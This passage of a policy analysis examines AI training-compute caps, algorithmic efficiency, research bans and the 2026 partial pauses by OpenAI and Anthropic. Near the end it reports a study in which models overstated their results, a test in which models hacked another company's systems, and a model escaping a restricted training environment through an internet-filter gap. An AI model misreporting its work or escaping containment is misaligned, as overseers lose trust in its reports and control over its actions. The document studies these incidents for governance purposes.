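The estimates also cover different stages of training. The most widely cited one, a threefold fall each year, covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large collection of data. Much recent progress has come from post-training, especially from teaching models to reason through problems before they answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes some of these gains, and its main estimate is a sixfold fall each year. A more direct method in the same paper, similar to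 Scher's, gave about a tenfold fall each year, but with results ranging from 2 to 400. Epoch AI's best guess, meant to cover all training, is also a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The data behind all these figures are thin, because companies often keep their training compute secret and tests become too easy within a few years. Some methods also assume that every company's algorithms are equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI, one critic argued that this assumption may have led one such study to overestimate the rate of algorithmic progress by as much as a factor of nine.

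A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that part of the measured progress comes from using a few older inventions in ever larger runs. Lowering the cap might even shrink some of the earlier compute savings. Regulators who relied on rates of progress from before the pause could lower the cap more than they needed to.

For a cap that covers all training, a tenfold efficiency improvement each year is a reasonable central estimate, but it is too uncertain for a fixed schedule. If the cap fell threefold a year while efficiency improved tenfold, the effective compute of permitted models would still grow 37-fold in three years. If the cap fell tenfold while efficiency improved only threefold, permitted models would get worse each year, and after three years they would have 1/37 of the original effective compute. Adjusting the cap according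 to the results of monitored runs would be safer, although the adjustments would always come a little late.

### How long a falling cap could last

A cap can't fall forever, because eventually ordinary equipment could exceed it. The 16 H100s that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored could break a cap of 10²² FLOP in about a week. The time a cap takes to fall to a given level is

years = log(starting cap ÷ final cap) ÷ log(annual improvement in efficiency)

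From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP is a 100-fold fall, which takes log 100 ÷ log 3 = 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year.

Enforcement would become difficult well before then. At the start, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the cap. To keep that time at two years, governments would have to reduce the maximum size of unmonitored clusters as fast as the cap falls. The table shows how soon the maximum would fall to a single H100 and the cap to 10²² FLOP.

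| Annual improvement in efficiency | Unmonitored clusters limited to one H100 | Cap reaches 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 20 times | 11 months | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 8 months | 1.1 years |

By the time the cap fell to 10²² FLOP, the largest unmonitored machine would be about a sixth as fast as an H100 and slower than the best desktop graphics cards. Governments would then have to inspect gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

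These times are for a cap that must hold capability exactly where it was when the treaty began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that someone worried about job losses might want this, because even slightly better models could have a large effect. The Institute's own main goal is to prevent superintelligence, so in principle it could accept permitted models improving until they were close to dangerous.

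Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with the methods available on the treaty's first day. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then leave a 1,000-fold margin. Better algorithms would use up that margin in 6.3 years if efficiency tripled annually, in 3 years if it improved tenfold and in 1.7 years if it improved 60-fold. Only then would the cap have to start falling. But if a dangerous model would take only 10²⁵ FLOP, the margin would be tenfold, and at the same rates of improvement it would last 2.1 years, one year and about seven months. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and regulators might not realise the margin had gone until a developer trained a dangerous model.

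Even with the larger margin and the slowest of these rates, the cap would reach 10²² FLOP after about ten and a half years. The MIRI agreement is meant to last for decades if necessary, so it also restricts research into better algorithms.

### The trade-off between a fixed and a falling cap

Lowering a cap limits what developers can train during a pause, but it leaves a larger overhang for them to use up if the pause ends suddenly. The illustrative calculation below shows the size of this effect in the earlier three-year example, where the hardware available for the largest run doubles every year and algorithmic efficiency triples. It assumes that the cap starts at the size of the largest feasible run and that developers may use any method within it. The lowered cap falls by two-thirds each year, which exactly offsets the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

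| Cap | Hardware | Growth in permitted effective compute | Growth in feasible effective compute | Jump if the cap ends suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Doubles every year | 27 times | 216 times | 8 times |
| Falling | Doubles every year | None | 216 times | 216 times |
| Fixed | Frozen | 27 times | 27 times | None (a ratio of 1) |
| Falling | Frozen | None | 27 times | 27 times |

With a fixed cap, permitted models improve steadily for three years. If the cap then ends, the largest run can immediately have 8 times as much effective compute as the rules allowed. With a falling cap, permitted models do not improve, but the jump is 216-fold. Freezing the hardware eliminates the jump under the fixed cap and reduces it to 27-fold under the falling cap.

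A cap that falls more slowly gives a result in between. If it shrinks by a factor of 1.73 each year, permitted effective compute grows 5.2-fold over the three years and the jump is about 42-fold. Multiplying these figures gives 216 again, as it does in the first two rows of the table. For any rate of decline,

growth during the pause × jump afterwards = hardware growth × algorithmic growth

Changing the cap therefore only moves growth from one period to the other. To reduce total growth, governments have to slow hardware growth or algorithmic progress.

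Faster algorithmic progress makes the choice harder. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a fixed cap would let permitted effective compute grow 1,000-fold in three years, and the later jump would still be 8-fold. A falling cap would prevent this growth but increase the later jump to 8,000-fold.

The starting level of a very low cap can also add more to the overhang than several years of lowering the cap. The MIRI agreement's limit is about 10,000 times below what the largest data centre could do in 100 days, so every jump in the table would be 10,000 times larger under that limit. If efficiency tripled each year, lowering the cap would take more than eight years to add another factor of 10,000.

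A fixed cap is better if permitted models will remain well short of dangerous for as long as the pause is likely to last. Researchers could study slightly stronger models each year, which Belrose considers essential for safety, and a sudden end to the pause would do less damage. A falling cap makes sense if permitted models are approaching a dangerous level, because even a gradual approach could then end in disaster. A falling cap is safest when governments have also stopped the chip stock from growing and expect the pause to hold. Governments could begin with a fixed cap and lower it only when tests showed that the safety margin was shrinking, but the Executive Council would then have to agree to the cut just when permitted models had become most valuable.

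### What training compute misses

All these calculations treat training compute as a good guide to what a model can do, but it is a worse guide than it was a few years ago. In an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI says that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of the compute used to train a model. Developers now get much of their progress from other stages, some of which regulators don't count.

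A small amount of compute spent on reasoning training can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which likely took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. With more time to reason before it answered, o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

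The MIRI agreement addresses part of this problem. It counts reinforcement learning, the main method for training models to reason, as training, and it limits post-training of older models to 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, used around 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, about a fifth of its pre-training compute. The limit would have blocked that run. But if efficiency tripled each year, the same training would fit under the limit about 20 months later, so this limit would have to fall too.

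Compute is harder to count when a model is distilled from another. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated with 3% of the compute. Regulators usually count the compute used to train the smaller model but not the larger one. A developer could therefore stay under a cap and still benefit from a much larger run completed before the pause. The list of approved techniques in the MIRI agreement could help, because it covers ways of generating data as well as training methods. The technical body would have to decide whether to allow distillation from models that exceeded the cap.

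A cap on training also does not limit how long a finished model may reason when people use it, or what tools they give it. A model with a web browser and a coding environment can do much more than the same model without them. Aguirre's limit on running speed addresses part of this problem. Aguirre estimates that a system like GPT-4 needs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to keep pace with a person reading and writing, which is roughly the peak speed of one to ten H100s. A limit in that range would keep a system from working much faster than a person, but a user could still let it work on a problem for weeks. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that if dangerous abilities require a lot of reasoning, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

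Lowering the cap would not solve these problems. Epoch AI argues that regular updates to the cap might be enough if only pre-training methods were improving. But developers keep adding new stages to training, and nobody understands well how much each stage contributes or how they interact.

One alternative is to regulate what models can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it would prefer this, but developers can't know a model's capabilities until they have trained it, and by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring the chips. A pause needs a limit that works before a dangerous model exists, so compute is still the more practical basis for a ban. Regulators can also use tests to decide when to stop a run or lower the cap.

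Epoch AI also suggests regulating particular uses of AI or whole organisations. Rules about use would come too late to stop anyone building a dangerous model. A cap on all the compute a company uses for AI development would be more useful during a pause, because regulators would not have to decide whether each operation counted as training, distillation or data generation. They would still have to separate development from running models for customers, and a company could disguise some development as that work.

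Aguirre would add legal liability, because a compute cap might not stop all dangerous systems unless it was very low. Developers would face the strictest liability, including personal criminal liability in some cases, for systems that are highly capable, general and able to act on their own. Companies would then have a reason to avoid building such systems even if the cap allowed them. Liability might deter a company that expects to face a court afterwards, but it would do little to restrain a government racing a rival.

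## Can research that makes AI cheaper to train be restricted?

A compute cap has to keep falling as research reduces the compute needed to train AI. Eventually it would reach the level of ordinary computers, so a pause meant to last for decades also has to slow that research. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so the cap might slow them without any rules about research. If it didn't, governments would have to restrict what people study, publish and teach.

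### How much compute new methods take

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips, because some methods need many chips at once but little arithmetic. ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took a negligible amount of training to develop, but its inventors used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible training.

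Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its leading model of 2019, would have allowed about half, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The transformer illustrates the problem. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the models in their paper, on one machine with eight chips. The MIRI agreement would let anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring, and at the working speed assumed earlier, those could repeat the work in 42 minutes:

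4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2,500 seconds

The agreement also limits the compute used in each training run, whereas Barnett's caps limit a researcher's total. Under the agreement, a team could therefore run any number of experiments below 10²² FLOP each.

These figures could be too low or too high. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and other teams often do the large tests that show whether a method works at scale. But researchers with less compute would waste less of it, by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on faster chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the company's chief executive has said that US bans on chip shipments were a real obstacle.

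Compute caps might restrict this research more in future. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of training, the compute used to develop each one has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers had more chips every year during the period Barnett studied, so the trend may overstate how much compute the innovations needed.

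### Gains that appear only at large scale

Barnett's count treats every innovation as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates how much each one contributed, and gives more reason to think that a cap would slow progress. It starts from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than half. Even after including the switch to the transformer and generous allowances for better data and other methods they could not test, the researchers found a total efficiency gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

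Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger runs. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the researchers estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change from an older type of network to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

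If that is right, a cap would stop existing methods from becoming more valuable and make it hard for researchers to recognise which new methods work best at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019. It offered little benefit in the small models on which researchers first tested it, but became important as models grew.

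The evidence for this is limited. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures are extrapolations from models of that size. The study also leaves out reasoning training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, fitted equations to historical models and found little sign that new methods had changed how performance scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the newer evidence convincing but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because runs were growing. Under a cap, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

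Scale-dependence also changes the size of the overhang. The earlier calculations assumed that a better algorithm helps small and large runs equally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to exploit them. In the notation used earlier, with C now measured relative to the base year, the formula becomes

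E = min(A, C) × C

Suppose again that hardware doubles and algorithmic efficiency triples each year for three years under a fixed cap. Algorithmic efficiency (A) reaches 27, but the cap holds compute (C) at 1, so the effective compute of permitted models stays at 1. If the cap then ends, C rises to 8 and effective compute rises to 8 × 8 = 64. That is a 64-fold jump, compared with 8-fold if algorithms helped equally at every scale.

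The effect probably lies between these two cases. The more the gains depend on scale, the more a cap holds back permitted models, but the larger the jump it leaves for later. Regulators might see little progress during the pause and wrongly conclude that researchers had found nothing important.

### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a long halt work. They worry about steady progress and also about sudden advances, which would give regulators little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. AI not based on deep learning might also need so little compute that inspectors watching data centres would miss it.

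Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites and the chip research discussed earlier. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

The treaty's technical body would include a Research Controls division, which would classify restricted work as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could do controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. The division could change these categories as technology changed, and would answer questions from researchers who were unsure whether a project was allowed.

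Paragraph 4 of the article also forbids helping with prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues wanted to cover projects split between countries, such as a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The wording would also cover a professor who explained a prohibited method to students, even if nobody in the class trained a model. Inspectors would help enforce these bans by checking mid-size training runs against the list of approved techniques.

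Under Article IX, a domestic agency in each country would explain the rules to researchers, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report prohibited discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related areas. They could also track where these people work, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from prohibited research. Article X adds protection for whistleblowers, including asylum for them and their families.

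Scher and colleagues think restricting this research is feasible because few people do the work that matters most. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If one official could interview 220 people a year, 23 officials could interview all the technical staff every year, and about 320 could interview everyone who attends the conferences. Governments could easily afford that. Detecting secret research would be harder, because an interview may not reveal what somebody does at home. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

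*Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private. It guesses that a ban on publishing them would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and leaves the rest to police and intelligence agencies. Of 70,000 people, the remaining 0.1% would be 70, enough for several teams the size of the eight-person group that wrote the transformer paper. But they would have no legal funding and few colleagues to check their work, so they would probably progress much more slowly than 70 researchers do now.

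### Precedents for restricting knowledge

The closest precedent for a ban on publishing AI algorithms is the "born secret" doctrine in US nuclear law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document.

US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment anyone creates it, but whether this "born secret" doctrine is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge blocked the article for several months. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. A government that applied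 the doctrine to AI research would face the same legal question, and other people might publish the research anyway.

Nuclear secrecy also has a physical backstop, because someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium. Chip controls could play a similar role for AI, which is a good reason to combine them with limits on research. But they would be weaker, since each new algorithm can reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

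The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies order patent applicants not to publish or even use their inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders for inventions related to cryptography. The law shows that a government can suppress individual discoveries without banning a whole field, but it depends on inventors applying for patents. Officials have no chance to intervene when a researcher posts a new training method online, which is why the reporting system in Article IX would matter.

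The history of encryption offers less support for a ban. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US arms-export rules that treated encryption software as a military item until 1996. But in 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. A court might still accept a narrow restriction if the government could show a grave danger. A ban on teaching and publishing would be much harder to defend than a ban on large training runs, because a ban on training runs mainly restricts what people do with machines.

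Scientists might also restrain themselves. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. They shared a concern about safety, and the guidelines let them continue most of their work. AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their research is, and many are employed by companies whose value depends on that research succeeding.

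Professional norms could still make a legal ban easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also cite a centre established in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful research. A similar programme for AI that paid all 5,000 technical staff $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of what five American technology companies plan to spend on capital projects this year.

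### Where to draw the line

Even if courts accepted a ban, officials would have to decide which research it covered. The transformer paper was mainly about machine translation, a specific application. Article VIII might have allowed the project, because nobody knew at the outset that the result would radically change general-purpose AI. A stricter rule against any new network design would have stopped it, along with much harmless work on translation, speech and medical images.

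Safety research raises the same difficulty, since a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful. Scher and colleagues hope to do negligible damage outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. They also say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. With boundaries this unclear and penalties this harsh, many researchers would avoid any work that might be restricted, including some of the safety work the pause is meant to make time for.

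Officials with the power to decide what scientists may discuss could also use that power against critics. Letting researchers appeal to an independent court would reduce this danger, although the court would need to hear secret evidence. The case for accepting these drawbacks is strongest if a pause must last several decades, because a compute cap alone probably could not sustain one that long.

### Plan A's open research

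Plan A would slow algorithmic progress too, but it would publish nearly all the research that continued. *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls this "total research transparency". Companies would train models and run experiments in special data centres that American and Chinese auditors monitor. Anyone could rent computing power there and get the same access as the companies' own researchers. The public could see the code, algorithms and experimental results, but not the models' weights.

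The plan would protect the weights by limiting all the data leaving these centres to about one megabyte a second and publishing a copy of everything that left. The weights of a large model might fill a terabyte, which would take more than 11 days to send even if nobody else used the connection. The limit would hardly slow the spread of ideas, because a written description of a new algorithm would take less than a second to send.

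The AI Futures Project chose openness mainly because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If only a few officials and company employees could see the research, the officials would depend on advice from the people they were regulating. Open research would let academics, rival companies and the public check whether a model was safe. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

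Openness would also mean companies gain much less from finding better algorithms, because they would have to share every discovery at once instead of keeping it from competitors. The plan gives the example of models that reason in a form humans cannot read. Many researchers think this would make AI less safe, but each company is tempted to develop it in case a rival does. Under full transparency, a company could see that no rival was seriously trying, and would get no lasting advantage from trying itself. Companies and countries that had fallen behind could also catch up, which the AI Futures Project wants because it fears that one company or government might otherwise gain too much power.

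However, secret projects could use the published methods. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan argues that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI despite limits on large data centres. To address this, the plan would have the United States and China limit algorithmic progress directly, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs.

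### What happens to unused algorithms

*AI 2040 transparency plan* compares total transparency with two more secretive arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work in a secure area but could go home, and auditors would publish edited reports. Under algorithmic security, researchers would have to stay inside and could not communicate with anyone outside. The plan very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security.

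The table applies these estimates to the three-year example, in which efficiency triples every year at full pace, for a 27-fold gain in total. At half pace, three years bring as much progress as a year and a half at full pace. The calculation treats the leaked share as a share of progress on a logarithmic scale, so a 67% leak at full pace gives a secret project about 9 times its starting efficiency (27^0.67).

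| Arrangement | Share that leaks | Secret project's gain at full pace | Secret project's gain at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 67% | 9.1 times | 3.0 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Slowing research to half pace and publishing all of it would help a secret project less than keeping research at full pace and publishing only some of it. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that the best protection is to avoid developing dangerous algorithms. But the benefit disappears if governments publish the research and fail to slow it.

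Secrecy may also fail faster than the estimates imply, because knowing that something is possible helps others do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI still doubts that such copying is enough for followers to catch up with the leaders. If a pause kept anyone from releasing a product that used a new method, a secret project would learn of the method later.

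These policies also differ in who could use the stored algorithms if the pause collapsed. With open research, every developer with enough chips could apply them immediately, so a jump would probably involve several competitors. Governments would know in advance which methods existed and could estimate the size of the jump. With secret research, one company or government could jump ahead of the rest.

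The MIRI agreement aims to keep the overhang as small as possible. In the three-year example, a complete halt to training with no limits on research or hardware left a 216-fold overhang. If a research ban halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the algorithmic factor would fall from 27 to about 5, and the overhang to about 42-fold. If the ban cut the pace by 90%, the overhang would be about 11-fold, mostly from hardware. Regulators would not see algorithms developed illegally, so a government could underestimate the overhang when deciding how to end the pause.

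### When AI systems do the research

A ban on this research works by influencing people, who fear prison, need salaries, answer questions and sometimes report their employers. An AI system can do research without most of these pressures, and its owner can copy it.

Today's systems are still much better at some parts of research than others. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether leading models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the models ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The models also overstated their results in their written reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve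 the task.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports similar findings from two case studies. The AI systems did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

Models are improving rapidly at tasks whose results a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, measured how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. For the best public models, the figure is now up to 27 hours, and it doubles about every 3.6 months. Negotiating a treaty might take a year or two, and if the trend continued for just one year, the figure would rise tenfold to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The paper also found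 that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

AI systems may therefore take over the search for small efficiency gains before they can invent something as important as the transformer. This has already begun in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, four recent improvements came from people working with AI systems. An earlier human contribution, a new training procedure called Muon, had cut the training time by 21%. The MIRI agreement would leave a machine with eight H100s unmonitored.

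If most progress comes from rare, large inventions, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, then restricting a few hundred leading researchers would still slow it considerably. This would stop working once AI systems no longer needed those researchers for the important ideas. Even before then, AI could let a small illegal group do the work of a much larger one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that 130 of the company's employees estimated how much one of its models increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat smaller, but officials who counted only the people in a group could still badly underestimate how much research it could do.

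Scher and colleagues hoped to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, partly because better algorithms could then make up for limits on hardware. If AI reaches that point first, the rules will have to cover the models that do the research and the chips they run on. Plan A, for example, classifies AI systems that do AI research as an extreme risk and would allow them to run only in the monitored research data centres, under special controls. Companies that sell access to other models could make those models refuse prohibited research and could record attempts to get around the refusals, but keeping these records would conflict with the plan's promise to let some customers use AI without anyone storing their data.

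Neither measure would control capable models that people have already downloaded. Those models could do research and test the results on the same 16 unmonitored H100s. A research ban would therefore be easier to enforce if governments adopted it before models that can do original AI research became available to download.

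## What still builds up when companies pause only some of their work?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, although no law required it. The pauses created little overhang because they were short. Most other research continued, so a longer pause of the same kind would create a large overhang.

### Three partial pauses

OpenAI's August pause followed an internal test in which several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. Smaller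 training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence about whether the large run would be safe. Many other research jobs waited until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with safety research moved first.

OpenAI lost time on its largest run but kept everything that would go into it, and researchers could learn from the smaller runs how to make the large one work better. In its announcement, OpenAI did not mention halting pre-training, the search for better algorithms or chip purchases. Its new monitoring outlasted the pause and adds about 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers.

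The September pause began after a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It then resumed frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

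In a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei says Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the pause.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations and other research |
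| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of the next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would now use the same chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't tell without seeing how the company uses its chips. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would slow progress in a way that delaying a single run does not.

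### Why six weeks may shrink to a few days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping research. When the run starts in January, it can use any methods researchers found in November and December, and any chips that arrived in the meantime. At the earlier example's rate of sixfold a year, feasible effective compute grows by 23% in six weeks. The January model could therefore be better than the November one would have been.

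Anthropic's researchers do lose six weeks of help from the new model. As a rough illustration, if the model would have made them 5% faster, six weeks without it would set them back by about two days. If it would have made them 7.5% faster, they would lose about three days. The loss would be much larger if new models did most of the research, because delaying one model would then delay nearly everything that came after it.

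Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of Anthropic's commercial position, since a company can lose customers when a product is six weeks late. The delay could still have a much smaller effect on when anyone builds a dangerous system.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this build-up of unused methods a "software overhang". Rivals could also steal the methods before the company uses them. Lifland concludes that a slowdown has to apply to research itself.

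### Capping the compute used for research

Many people in the industry now talk about "pacing" AI instead of pausing it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast development goes, and complains that nobody knows how this would work in practice. The most detailed answer so far is Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research.

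A cap like this requires the company to account for all its computing. Dean and Larsen would have it log every job, with its chip-hours, chip type, responsible person, code, and data. If an AI agent started the job, the log would identify the agent. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the company would measure its use of different chips in a common unit such as H100-equivalents.

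The company might publish the totals every two weeks. Each report would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies that the outside auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects classified as unrelated to capabilities. These projects would be chosen at random, weighted by compute, so a company could not easily hide a large one. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety framework that companies publish under a California law, SB 53, and later move them to financial disclosures or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

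Once outsiders could trust the figures, the company would move compute from capabilities research to other uses. The table shows Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company before and after such a change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer data later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
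| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think that would be enough to make AI safe, and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or the MIRI agreement.

A simple formula helps explain why this would slow progress so much more than Anthropic's delay. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

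software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research compute from 66% of the total to 15% leaves 23% of the original amount. If the company has as much labour as before, progress falls to 0.23^0.45, or about half its former speed. But AI systems do part of the labour, and the cap also covers the chips they run on. If AI systems did all the labour and their work shrank in proportion to the compute, progress would fall to 23% of its former speed. The cap would also leave less compute for training runs.

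METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and attributes more of the acceleration to growth in research compute, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips. If Tadepalli is right, limiting chips would be an effective way to slow research.

### Switching the chips back

A cap on research compute prevents much of the software overhang, because researchers discover fewer methods and the company can use the ones they do discover. If research moved at half the pace, the threefold yearly gain in the earlier example would be only 1.7-fold.

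The chips that now serve customers could run experiments again as soon as the company or the government dropped the cap. Raising research's share of compute from 15% back to 66% would multiply research compute by 4.4, and research would go almost twice as fast with the same labour. If the company had also doubled its chip stock during a one-year cap, it would have twice as much research compute as before the cap. Serving more customers would help pay for the extra chips.

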